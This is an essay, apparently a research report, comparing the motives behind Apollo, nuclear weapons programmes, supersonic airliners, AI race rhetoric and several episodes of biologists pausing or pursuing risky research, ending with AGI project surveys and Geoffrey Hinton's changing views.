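In November 1962 President Kennedy met NASA's leaders to discuss whether spending about $400 million more would bring the Moon landing forward by up to six months. The JFK Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House* records a long disagreement about the reasons for going. James Webb, NASA's administrator, wanted the United States to be pre-eminent in space generally, and warned that many scientists doubted the landing should come first. Kennedy replied that everything NASA did should be tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Otherwise, he said, they should not be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

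He complained that the United States had been telling everyone for five years that it was pre-eminent, but nobody believed it. It had launched more satellites than the Soviet Union and was ahead in science. Experts had told him that a $125 million instrument at Stanford made the country number one in the world, but he could not remember what it was until someone reminded him that it was a particle accelerator. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said. A government that wants prestige has to choose an achievement, such as putting a man on the Moon, that almost anyone will recognise as a victory, even if they know nothing about the subject.

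Kennedy mentioned defense as well as prestige. He said space would not deserve such priority "except for the defense implications", and then that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". In this meeting he treated the space race as a means of winning the Cold War, whereas critics such as George Grant thought it had become an end in itself.

According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, President Kennedy offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a joint mission ten days after announcing the goal of a Moon landing, and proposed one again at the United Nations in September 1963. A joint landing would have satisfied curiosity about the Moon, but it would have given up the chance to beat the Soviet Union. Kennedy may have expected a refusal, but if he meant the offers, he was willing to give up that chance in return for lower costs or better relations.

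That September, in a recording released by the JFK Library (2011), Kennedy told Webb that they needed a military use for the spending, because without one "it does look like a stunt". The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) describes this as perhaps the lowest point in his enthusiasm for the project, so it may not reflect his usual view. But it shows that he doubted whether prestige alone could keep the project funded.

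From 1960 to 1973 Apollo cost American taxpayers $25.8 billion, equal to about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The government ended the programme after six landings, by which time the race was over, though the Moon was as interesting as before. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, will have cost roughly $105 billion by its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo at the same stage. Some of the difference may come from better technology and building on earlier work, but Dreier also writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win".

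### Three explanations for the bomb

Few governments have explained their nuclear weapons as frankly as Webb and McNamara explained Apollo. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations, which he called models. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, wrote that most scholars and officials assumed the first:

- **Security.** A state builds the bomb because it faces a serious military threat, especially from a nuclear-armed rival, and has no ally it can rely on.
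- **Domestic politics.** Scientists, military officers or politicians want the bomb for their own reasons and persuade the government that it needs one.
- **Norms.** Leaders see the bomb as something that a modern or powerful state ought to have, much as they see flags, airlines and Olympic teams.

In the domestic model, weapons often start in state laboratories, where scientists favour a new design "simply because it is technically exciting" and because it brings them money and prestige. The scientists then look for a military sponsor and a threat that would justify the design, so their curiosity could shape a government's policy.

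Sagan thinks India fits this model best. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, but India waited until 1974 to test its own. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists, and reportedly told her defence minister only ten days before the test. Her government was unpopular after a recession and riots, and public support for her rose by a third the following month. She was also breaking a rail strike at the time, which may account for some of the rise. Gandhi never explained her decision, so the case for a domestic motive is circumstantial, as Sagan admits.

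France is his main example of a country that built the bomb for status. It began secret weapons research in December 1954 and set aside money for a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which the usual security explanation treats as the turning point. That explanation holds that French leaders doubted the United States would risk its own cities to protect Paris, and decided to build a bomb after American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat forced France and Britain to withdraw from Egypt. But Britain already had the bomb and had to withdraw anyway. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and four other European countries that could have built a bomb also faced a Soviet threat, and none of them did.

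Sagan argues that France wanted the bomb so that it could remain a great power while it was losing its empire. When a strategist sent President Charles de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, de Gaulle replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

These arguments are weaker against security in general than against Suez as an explanation for the French programme. The Soviet threat was older than the programme, so the dates do not rule it out as a motive. The other countries also differed from France in important ways. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Sweden did serious research on a bomb before giving up the idea in the 1960s.

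De Gaulle gave both reasons. In 1959 he asked President Eisenhower whether future American presidents would sacrifice their cities for Berlin, Brussels and Paris, and told him that a France without world responsibilities would be unworthy of herself. He probably saw these as the same concern, because a country that relied on another for its survival was less safe and, in his eyes, less fully a country.

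In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago (2025) defends the security model by arguing that threats shape both domestic politics and ideas about status. *Why Do States Build*, from the US Air Force's Air University, treats the three models as pressures that act on a state together. The second view fits France better because it does not require choosing one of de Gaulle's reasons as the real one.

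Ideas about what is prestigious can also change. Sagan argues that a nuclear test brought a country prestige in the 1960s, but that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later made it more respectable not to have the bomb. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons. Many of its officials argued that giving them up was the best way to raise the country's standing, and by June 1996 Ukraine had none left. Western money and the threat of economic isolation also influenced the decision, but the treaty made both easier to accept. A government that wants status may therefore hold back from a technology if other countries admire restraint more.

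### The supersonic airliner that Congress stopped

The Wiesner Committee had also warned Kennedy in 1961 that the Soviet Union, and possibly Britain, were overtaking the United States in supersonic airliners. In November 1962, Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner together, Concorde. The following June, Kennedy announced a larger and faster American competitor, with the government paying most of the development cost. President Nixon defended the project in 1969 by saying that supersonic airliners were going to be built, and the only question was whether passengers would fly in American or foreign ones.

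In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding the American supersonic airliner, the Senate by 51 to 46. The government had spent about $1 billion on the aircraft, which had never flown.

The cost was easy to see because Congress had to approve it every year. Critics such as Senator William Proxmire asked why taxpayers should finance an aircraft for wealthy passengers when private investors would not. The public could also judge the noise for themselves. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test people's reactions, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and large conservation groups later joined the campaign. No branch of the armed forces needed the aircraft, so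 its supporters could not easily justify it on grounds of national defence.

But Concorde had no military sponsor either, and it had organised opponents. Its cost rose from less than £200 million to more than £1 billion. A treaty with no withdrawal clause saved it. When a new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue. Concorde entered service in 1976, and only the British and French national airlines bought it, taking 14 aircraft in all.

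High cost, organised opposition and the lack of a military sponsor were therefore not enough to stop a prestige project. Opponents also needed a chance to vote it down. Apollo's opponents had that chance every year, because Congress funded it only one year at a time, as Johnson reminded Webb in 1961. But Apollo was competing with the Soviet Union, while the American airliner was competing mainly with two allies, and losing to them would have embarrassed the United States but hardly frightened it.

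### What countries want from AI

Prestige's role in the Moon landing is fairly easy to see because the landing had so little practical use. AI has many military and commercial uses, so a goal in a national AI strategy can refer to status, security or trade. In 2017 China's government set out to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and compared the contest with the space race. Both governments want to be first, but leading in AI could also bring more exports and better weapons.

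Kennedy's complaint about the Stanford accelerator suggests that one way to tell the motives apart is to ask who is meant to notice the technology. A secret military system cannot impress anyone abroad, so prestige is an unlikely reason to pay for it. Targets for a country's world ranking look more like status-seeking, as does a national chatbot that few citizens choose to use. Such a chatbot may resemble the unprofitable national airlines that Sagan describes.

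The comparison with airlines is imperfect, because a government may reasonably fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. But Bennett School (2026) points out that any national digital infrastructure needs traded components, many of which only a few manufacturers make, and that countries also depend on foreign companies for data, models and applications. A domestic model that runs on imported chips therefore gives a country only partial independence. Partial independence may still be worth paying for, so a weak security argument does not prove that the real motive is pride.

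Commercial interests are just as hard to separate from security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. He may well believe it, but the belief is also convenient for someone who invests in technology companies. Bennett School notes that the Trump administration chose to support Silicon Valley's leading companies but has repeatedly changed its mind about restricting trade. These reversals suggest that it cares about both security, which is a reason to keep restrictions, and those companies' sales, which are a reason to drop them.

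*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety. Talk of a race can help start one, because a government that hears its rival promise to win has a reason to speed up, and the rival can then cite this as proof that it was right. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The recommendation was public, so Chinese officials could read it too.

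Kennedy's 1961 announcement that the United States would land on the Moon may have started the Moon race. In late 1962 the United States had no solid evidence of a Soviet landing programme. According to NASA, the Soviet Union had not yet committed to one and did not think the Americans were serious. The Soviet Union approved a landing programme in 1964. It might have tried to reach the Moon anyway, but Kennedy had given it a much stronger reason.

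Others reply that the stakes in AI are real, even if people exaggerate the race. Even oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an Austrian study whose subtitle calls the AI race "the race that isn't one", finds that AI is already changing military doctrine and the balance of power between states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. It argues that traditional arms control would suit AGI poorly and that the competition could itself be one of the greatest dangers.

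If AGI would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to worry, whether or not their leaders care about prestige. The same was true of the bomb. De Gaulle's pride was involved, but Soviet missiles were still dangerous. A government with this fear, however, would want the capability even if nobody else knew about it. It should also be willing to slow down if it could verify that its rivals had done the same, whereas a government that wanted the glory of being first would lose that glory by slowing down.

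## When have biologists held back, and when have they gone ahead?

Scientists, like governments, can lose the glory of being first if they agree to stop their work. Biologists have still stopped several times, and they usually published their reasons. In 1974 they halted some genetic engineering until they could agree on rules. In 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror-image bacteria, which some of them had been working towards. But in 2011 two teams made a bird flu virus more transmissible, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

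### A halt that everyone observed

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, began a project to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria. From the summer of 1971 other scientists worried that the bacteria might infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues published a simpler way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria. Mertz and Berg would probably have copied foreign DNA in bacteria first if they had not waited.

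Many laboratories could use the new method, so one professor's caution was no longer enough to prevent potentially dangerous experiments. Berg gathered seven scientists in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and their open letter appeared in *Science* that July. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues urged everyone in the field to join them in putting off two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

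In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They decided to resume the research under strict guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its rules in June 1976. Luis Campos, a historian interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting messy, though people often remember it as a model of scientific responsibility. He says the participants began to set guidelines only after the lawyers had mentioned liability.

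The halt set the scientists back less than it might seem. Seven months passed between the letter and the meeting, and because everybody stopped, nobody risked losing a discovery to a rival who kept working. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and the patent later earned the university and its partner more than $200 million.

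The scientists also had reason to fear for themselves. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, lists laboratory staff first, before the public and the environment, in describing what the precautions were meant to protect. A biologist who accidentally made a dangerous bacterium might be the first to catch it, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos never expected their bomb to be dropped on them.

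The danger turned out to be very small or absent. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but came to regard the fears as irrational. When Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, according to Distillations magazine. By 2004 he considered the episode a success because it had won the public's trust and headed off restrictive laws. He writes that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want outsiders to set the rules. Caution therefore served their professional interests as well as safety, and we cannot tell how cautious they would have been out of concern for safety alone.

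### A pause after the results were in

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it has rarely spread from one person to another. Virologists disagreed about whether it could ever spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Making such a virus was the most convincing way to find out whether it was possible, as had been the case with the hydrogen bomb.

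NIH had funded both teams. The work's stated purpose was to protect public health by identifying which changes made the virus more transmissible, so that scientists could watch for them in wild birds and prepare vaccines in time. Infection Control Today (2026) makes much the same case for gain-of-function research in general, which alters a germ or toxin to study features such as how easily it spreads.

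Critics such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought these benefits were small. They argued that testing of wild and farmed birds was too patchy and slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread, and that a change that mattered in one strain might do nothing in another. They also argued that safer experiments could provide much of the useful knowledge. Supporters answered that health officials did use the findings when judging which new strains to worry about. That use is real, but it is modest compared with the possibility that an escaped virus would start a pandemic.

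Few laboratories could do this work safely, and two of them finished at almost the same time and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. The following month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, partly to give themselves time to explain the benefits of the research. It lasted about a year. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full in May and June 2012, while the pause was still on. The pause delayed the two teams' next experiments, but they still got full credit for the disputed ones.

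In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies of flu and two coronaviruses. It resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review process. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the pause ended, as if the work had carried on in the background. Some of it may have continued legitimately, since the pause applied only to federal money and the government exempted several projects. The pause seems to have delayed publication more than it changed researchers' minds.

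US policy has since become much stricter. The Biden administration wrote new rules, but Reason (2025) reports that the Trump administration suspended them before they took effect. An executive order in May 2025 then called for a replacement, and within days NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement did not arrive until July 2026.

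The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for any project that is meant or likely to make a germ more dangerous in one of seven ways, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body must review borderline projects. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a short list of germs, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences.

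Scientists still judge their own projects first. They must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that it does not. Someone who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not bind researchers who use only private money, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would require new laws.

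### The scientist who told sixty people

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, in practice needed nobody's permission to edit the genes of human embryos. In November 2018 the world learned that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos he had edited. The risk falls on the children and any descendants who inherit the changes, none of whom could agree to it.

He Jiankui had altered a gene that HIV uses to infect cells, and had recruited couples in which the husband had HIV. A routine procedure already prevented fathers from passing on the virus, so the editing could only protect the children from infection later in life. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, told him that it met no real medical need. The team knew before transferring one twin's embryo that its editing was incomplete and would not protect her, but He said the parents had chosen to proceed. She was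 exposed to the experiment's risks without its promised benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a purely medical purpose.

The best evidence of He Jiankui's ambition is his March 2017 application for ethical approval, quoted by the journalist Cohen (2019) in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*. In it, he promised the greatest achievement in science and medicine since in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and mentioned that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. Applicants often oversell their projects, but few mention the prize. The geneticist Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped to organise the summit where He presented the work, said in *In the eye of a science storm* that He had a big ego and "wanted to be the first to do this". Chinese investigators concluded that he had sought "personal fame and gain", though they published no documents to support this.

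He also worked in a field where laboratories were competing to be the first to edit each species, and where supplies for gene editing cost a few hundred dollars. "We lost the mouse. But we won the sheep, the goat, and the monkey", a Shanghai biologist told MIT Technology Review.

Money may also have motivated He. In 2017 he asked a consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", and in 2018 he discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor. Ryan Ferrell, who had been his publicist, told Cohen that He cared little for wealth except as a way to change things. Ferrell may have been biased, but the records do fit fame better than money as a motive. He could have had either motive and still sincerely believed he was helping the families.

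He Jiankui's public calls for caution did not restrain him. In early 2017 he told a small meeting in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied for ethical approval. That summer, with couples already enrolled, he warned a conference that a single failure might kill the field.

Ferrell listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing. Several objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling him why it was wrong, then assumed He would stop. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry", Porteus said later, according to Sentinel Colorado. When He emailed Mello the news of the pregnancy, Mello replied that he was glad for him but would rather not hear any more about it. Stephen Quake, He's former adviser at Stanford,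 says he had discouraged the experiment, but his emailed reply began "Wow, that's quite an achievement!", according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

These people did not stop He because none of them made the matter public. Some thought they had dissuaded him, and others considered it none of their business. The bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had also tried to talk him out of it, said people had not known what to do. According to *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui’s CRISPR babies* (Greely, 2021), the summit's organisers heard rumours about a month before the summit, when the twins had already been born or were about to be.

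Some critics blame a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which said that trials of this kind "might be permitted" under strict conditions. He Jiankui insisted that he had met them all. Alta Charo, who helped write the report, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have changed his mind, and she is probably right, since he ignored the report's conditions. But a flat prohibition might have made it clearer to the sixty other people who knew about the experiment that they should tell someone.

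He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. One of his company's advisers had asked him why he needed to take such a risk with his career, yet the criticism seemed to surprise him. The threat of disgrace can't deter someone who expects praise. Zadeh reports that He, now free, still thinks people will one day see him as a pioneer.

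### The builders who changed their minds

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands, but life on Earth almost always uses only one of them. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms, and nobody has made one. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

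In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose exciting, risky projects to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, and chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, told Ornes. The foundation gave grants to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Zadeh puts the total at around $4 million, while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million.

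The team hoped mirror bacteria would manufacture drugs, but Adamala gave Zadeh a different motive. If they could make a mirror cell, she said, they could make anything and would understand every step that life requires. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), the warning she and others later published in *Science*, also lists "curiosity" before "plausible applications" in explaining why researchers began the work.

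Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out in the 1990s that a mirror organism might be immune to attack by ordinary life. But no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting, according to Glass, and the biologists who did attend were thinking about whether they could build such an organism. Like the people who clicked on Hsee and Ruan's pictures of bugs, they did not think much about the consequences until somebody asked about them.

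Here someone outside the field raised the question. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to look into mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he took his concerns to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope. By late 2023 a group that included Adamala was trying to disprove the claim that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. The group could not disprove it. Adamala says she changed her mind gradually. Glass says he began to feel ill as he realised where twenty years of his own work might lead.

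In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. Two of the 38 wrote for Think Global Health the following spring that they knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal. They can't know about secret work, but openly funded research toward mirror life seems to have ended.

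Much of the response has consisted of statements. UNESCO recommended a global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that no one should ever create it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and some other funders have ruled out funding it. The US policy of July 2026 goes further and bars federal funding for work on mirror organisms, though a federal agency was funding the first steps toward them seven years earlier.

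Some biologists think the alarm is excessive. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects a mirror organism to do badly in a world full of competitors and food it can't use. He also asks what useful discoveries people will prevent by worrying 25 years in advance. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment, since the decisive test would require making the organism.

### What the cases have in common

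| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Gene-edited babies | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A fast-growing number of laboratories | A few specialised laboratories | Many scientists with access to a fertility clinic | Nobody yet |
| Credit on offer | Opening up a new field | Settling a dispute about pandemics | The first edited children | The first life unrelated to any other |
| Claimed purpose | Basic biology, then medicines | Surveillance and vaccines | Protection from HIV | New drugs and an understanding of cells |
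| Who would bear the harm | Laboratory staff, then the public | People everywhere | The children and their descendants | Possibly most living things |
| What stood in the way | A moratorium, then rules | Pauses, then a US funding ban | Private objections, then prison | A public warning and refusals to fund |

The number of teams able to do the work does not explain who was willing to stop. Very few teams could do the bird flu experiments, and both of the leading ones went ahead, whereas the recombinant DNA moratorium held even though the method was spreading quickly. But the number of people a project needs does affect whether one person can go ahead despite objections. Most of the scientists He Jiankui consulted doubted or opposed his plan, but gene editing was so cheap that one determined person was enough. Building a mirror bacterium would take large sums and several kinds of expertise,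 so one person could not do it if most specialists and funders refused.

Berg thinks money makes a difference. He says Asilomar worked partly because the scientists acted before an entrenched opposition had formed, and he doubts that the same approach could settle modern disputes, which often involve "economic self-interest". In 1974 there was no genetic engineering industry to lose sales. There is no market for mirror bacteria either, and the scientists who warned about them want research on mirror drugs to continue. He Jiankui, by contrast, was already looking for investors. But the bird flu researchers had no product to sell. Their grants and reputations depended on their work, and they defended it as firmly as any company would have.

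The cases differ most clearly in who gave the warning. Some of the people who called for a halt to recombinant DNA and mirror life research had hoped to do the work themselves. They were hard to dismiss because they understood the science and seemed to be arguing against their own interests. Many critics of the bird flu studies worked in neighbouring fields, so flu researchers could reply that these critics did not understand the work and had nothing to lose if it stopped.

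Berg and Adamala may have listened when others did not because a plan is easier to give up than work already done. Both first heard the objection from other scientists, in private, before they had a result to defend. The bird flu teams faced objections after they had finished the experiments and written the papers, and He Jiankui met much of his criticism after enrolling his first couples.

Giving up a prize can also bring a different kind of credit, and it is easier to stop in a field that honours people for stopping. The public admired Berg and his colleagues for raising the alarm, and the scientists who warned about mirror life got a paper in *Science*. There is no sign that Adamala or Glass stopped for that reason, and Adamala says she is embarrassed that she was not the first to raise the risks.

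### Is it easy to renounce what nobody can make yet?

The scientists who warned against mirror life estimated that a mirror organism was 10 to 30 years away. A scientist who renounces it gives up a distant possibility and can spend those decades on other work. That choice arguably proves little about what the same scientist would do if success were a month away.

The current dispute about mirror ribosomes supports the objection, because scientists largely agree about mirror life, which is remote, but disagree about this nearer and more useful step towards it. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could produce mirror drugs cheaply. Adamala would stop short of building one, because she thinks mirror life would be fairly straightforward afterwards. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards a mirror ribosome for a decade. He considers mirror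 life far beyond present science, and warned in *Nature* in 2025 against letting anxiety obscure how much is unknown. His laboratory said that year that it was still "years away" from success.

Each side prefers the limit on research that would disrupt its own work least. In slides presented to the National Academies, the group that issued the warning proposed that work should continue on ordinary synthetic cells, which Adamala and Glass study. Zhu would lose ten years of work if the limit were set at the ribosome. This suggests that willingness to stop depends partly on what each person has already invested, though it doesn't show who is right about the danger, and synthetic cells have plenty of harmless uses.

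Recombinant DNA is the best answer to the objection. In 1974, scientists were ready to run those experiments but chose not to. They expected to resume soon, though, and most of them did.

Biologists' longer refusal to produce gene-edited babies is easy to overlook because it made no news. Many laboratories could have tried by 2018, but only He Jiankui's is known to have done so. Some scientists at the others must have thought it wrong. However, many countries already had laws or funding rules against it, so their scientists were not choosing freely.

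If restraint is easy only while success is distant, that is a reason to make binding rules early. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend that American policymakers start now on the measures that take longest, such as legislation and treaties. Glass expects the pressure to come later, from business. He told Zadeh that he can imagine a drug company announcing that it will build mirror life and asking everyone to trust its containment.

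## What do AI researchers and companies say drives them, and do their actions fit?

AI is already under the commercial pressure that Glass expects mirror life to face. Yet the companies that build it usually say they want to benefit humanity, and seldom say they do it for money. Their researchers, when asked, often say that the problems interest them. Private emails, pay and resignations offer a partial check on both claims.

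### Seventy-two projects, three of them for profit

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every project in the world that aimed to build AGI, and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Most of the increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum also searched a database of start-ups and a code-sharing site, and worked out that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

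For each project, they read papers, websites and news articles and recorded its stated goals. A project could state several. "Humanitarian" meant building AGI to benefit humanity, for example by reducing poverty or disease. "Intellectualist" meant building AGI for the achievement itself or using it to gain knowledge. They counted only explicit statements, so a company that was plainly developing a product to sell did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. The table gives the main results, with the original 45 projects recoded under the 2020 rules.

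| Stated goal | The 45 projects found in 2017 | The 70 now known to have been active in 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| None found | 10 | 17 | 18 |

In 2020, 45 of the projects belonged to for-profit corporations, but only three projects named profit as a goal, and three corporate projects explicitly rejected it. Most corporate projects (26 of 45) said they wanted to benefit humanity, while most university projects (12 of 15) said they wanted to advance knowledge. No project named military advantage or personal benefit as a goal, though earlier writers had suggested that some builders would want them.

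These answers are weaker evidence about motives than they seem, because the question was mainly about what the AGI was for. Someone who loves the problem and someone who wants a Nobel Prize could both truthfully say that AGI should cure diseases.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded whether each project paid any attention to safety, which is a weak test of whether its stated humanitarian goals were sincere. Among projects with only humanitarian goals, 11 of 20 at least acknowledged that AGI could be unsafe, compared with 4 of 11 with only intellectual goals. We would expect this difference if the humanitarian goals were sincere, but the numbers are small and a project can acknowledge a risk without acting on it. Of all 72 projects, 18 had any dedicated safety work.

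Nine projects had military connections, usually research funding, and eight of those nine had stated intellectual goals. The researchers and their funders probably had different motives. A university group can take a defence agency's money to work on a problem it finds interesting, and the agency may fund the work for its own reasons.

Both surveys are now out of date. They gave a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind, and 30 of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, perhaps because the field has become too large. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) notes that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out specifically to develop AGI, and that Meta, Microsoft and others have since adopted much the same aim.

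### Why published goals mislead

Cook found no mention of personal interest in the game-AI papers he read. But when he asked researchers an open question about their motives, before suggesting any answers, about half brought it up and none brought up commercialisation. A few had published something simply because they were proud of it.

Cook's account of his own career shows how the gap arises. As a doctoral student he built ANGELINA, a program that designs video games, to find out whether it could be done. In his first paper, he said instead that programs like it could ease the burden on game developers. He had no evidence for this, but he was new to the field and felt safest giving the reasons that other papers gave. He calls this the beginning of "hiding or reshaping motivations" for academic readers, and says most academics treat the practice as a fact of life. It continues when they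 apply for money. In 80% of the proposals for 17 large British grants for game AI, the applicants promised to strengthen the national economy.

Academics who were curious wrote about how useful their research was to business, while companies building AGI wrote about humanity and hardly mentioned business. Both gave reasons that suited their audiences, since reviewers and funders like research to be useful, and recruits, regulators and the public would rather hear that a company wants to do good. A published goal may still be true, but it is poor evidence of what would make the people behind it stop their work.

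### What Hinton has said, and when

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, has explained his motives more often than almost anyone else in the field, and his explanations have changed.

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports a conversation at the Royal Society in London between Hinton, then at Google, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose recent book had drawn public attention to the dangers of superintelligence. When Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", echoing Oppenheimer's remark about the hydrogen bomb.

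Hinton's answer is better evidence than Oppenheimer's original remark because he was talking about work he was still doing, had nothing to gain from the answer, and had just described the harm he expected. His career also fits what he said. He took up neural networks in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and for decades they offered little prospect of money or fame. By 2015 he had both, and Google had paid $44 million for the small company he founded with two students.

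But Hinton also told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. That distance may have made it easy for him to carry on, just as it was fairly easy for biologists to give up mirror life because it was decades away. A writer in the London Review of Books heard the remark differently, as a mild rebuke to the questioner that society shouldn't rely on individual scientists to hold back. Both readings could be right, since Hinton could have been admitting a weakness while also thinking that other people ought to have planned for it.

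In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. For years he had answered questions about the dangers by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but according to McNicoll, in *Geoffrey Hinton*, he no longer did. His forecast had changed from his earlier view that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

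Hinton has since called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in an interview with The New Yorker. That is only partly true, because in 2015 he had already said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He kept working despite knowing the argument, and left when the danger seemed close. In his case, curiosity seems to have outweighed the danger only while it was distant, though he was also 75 when he left and had little more to prove.

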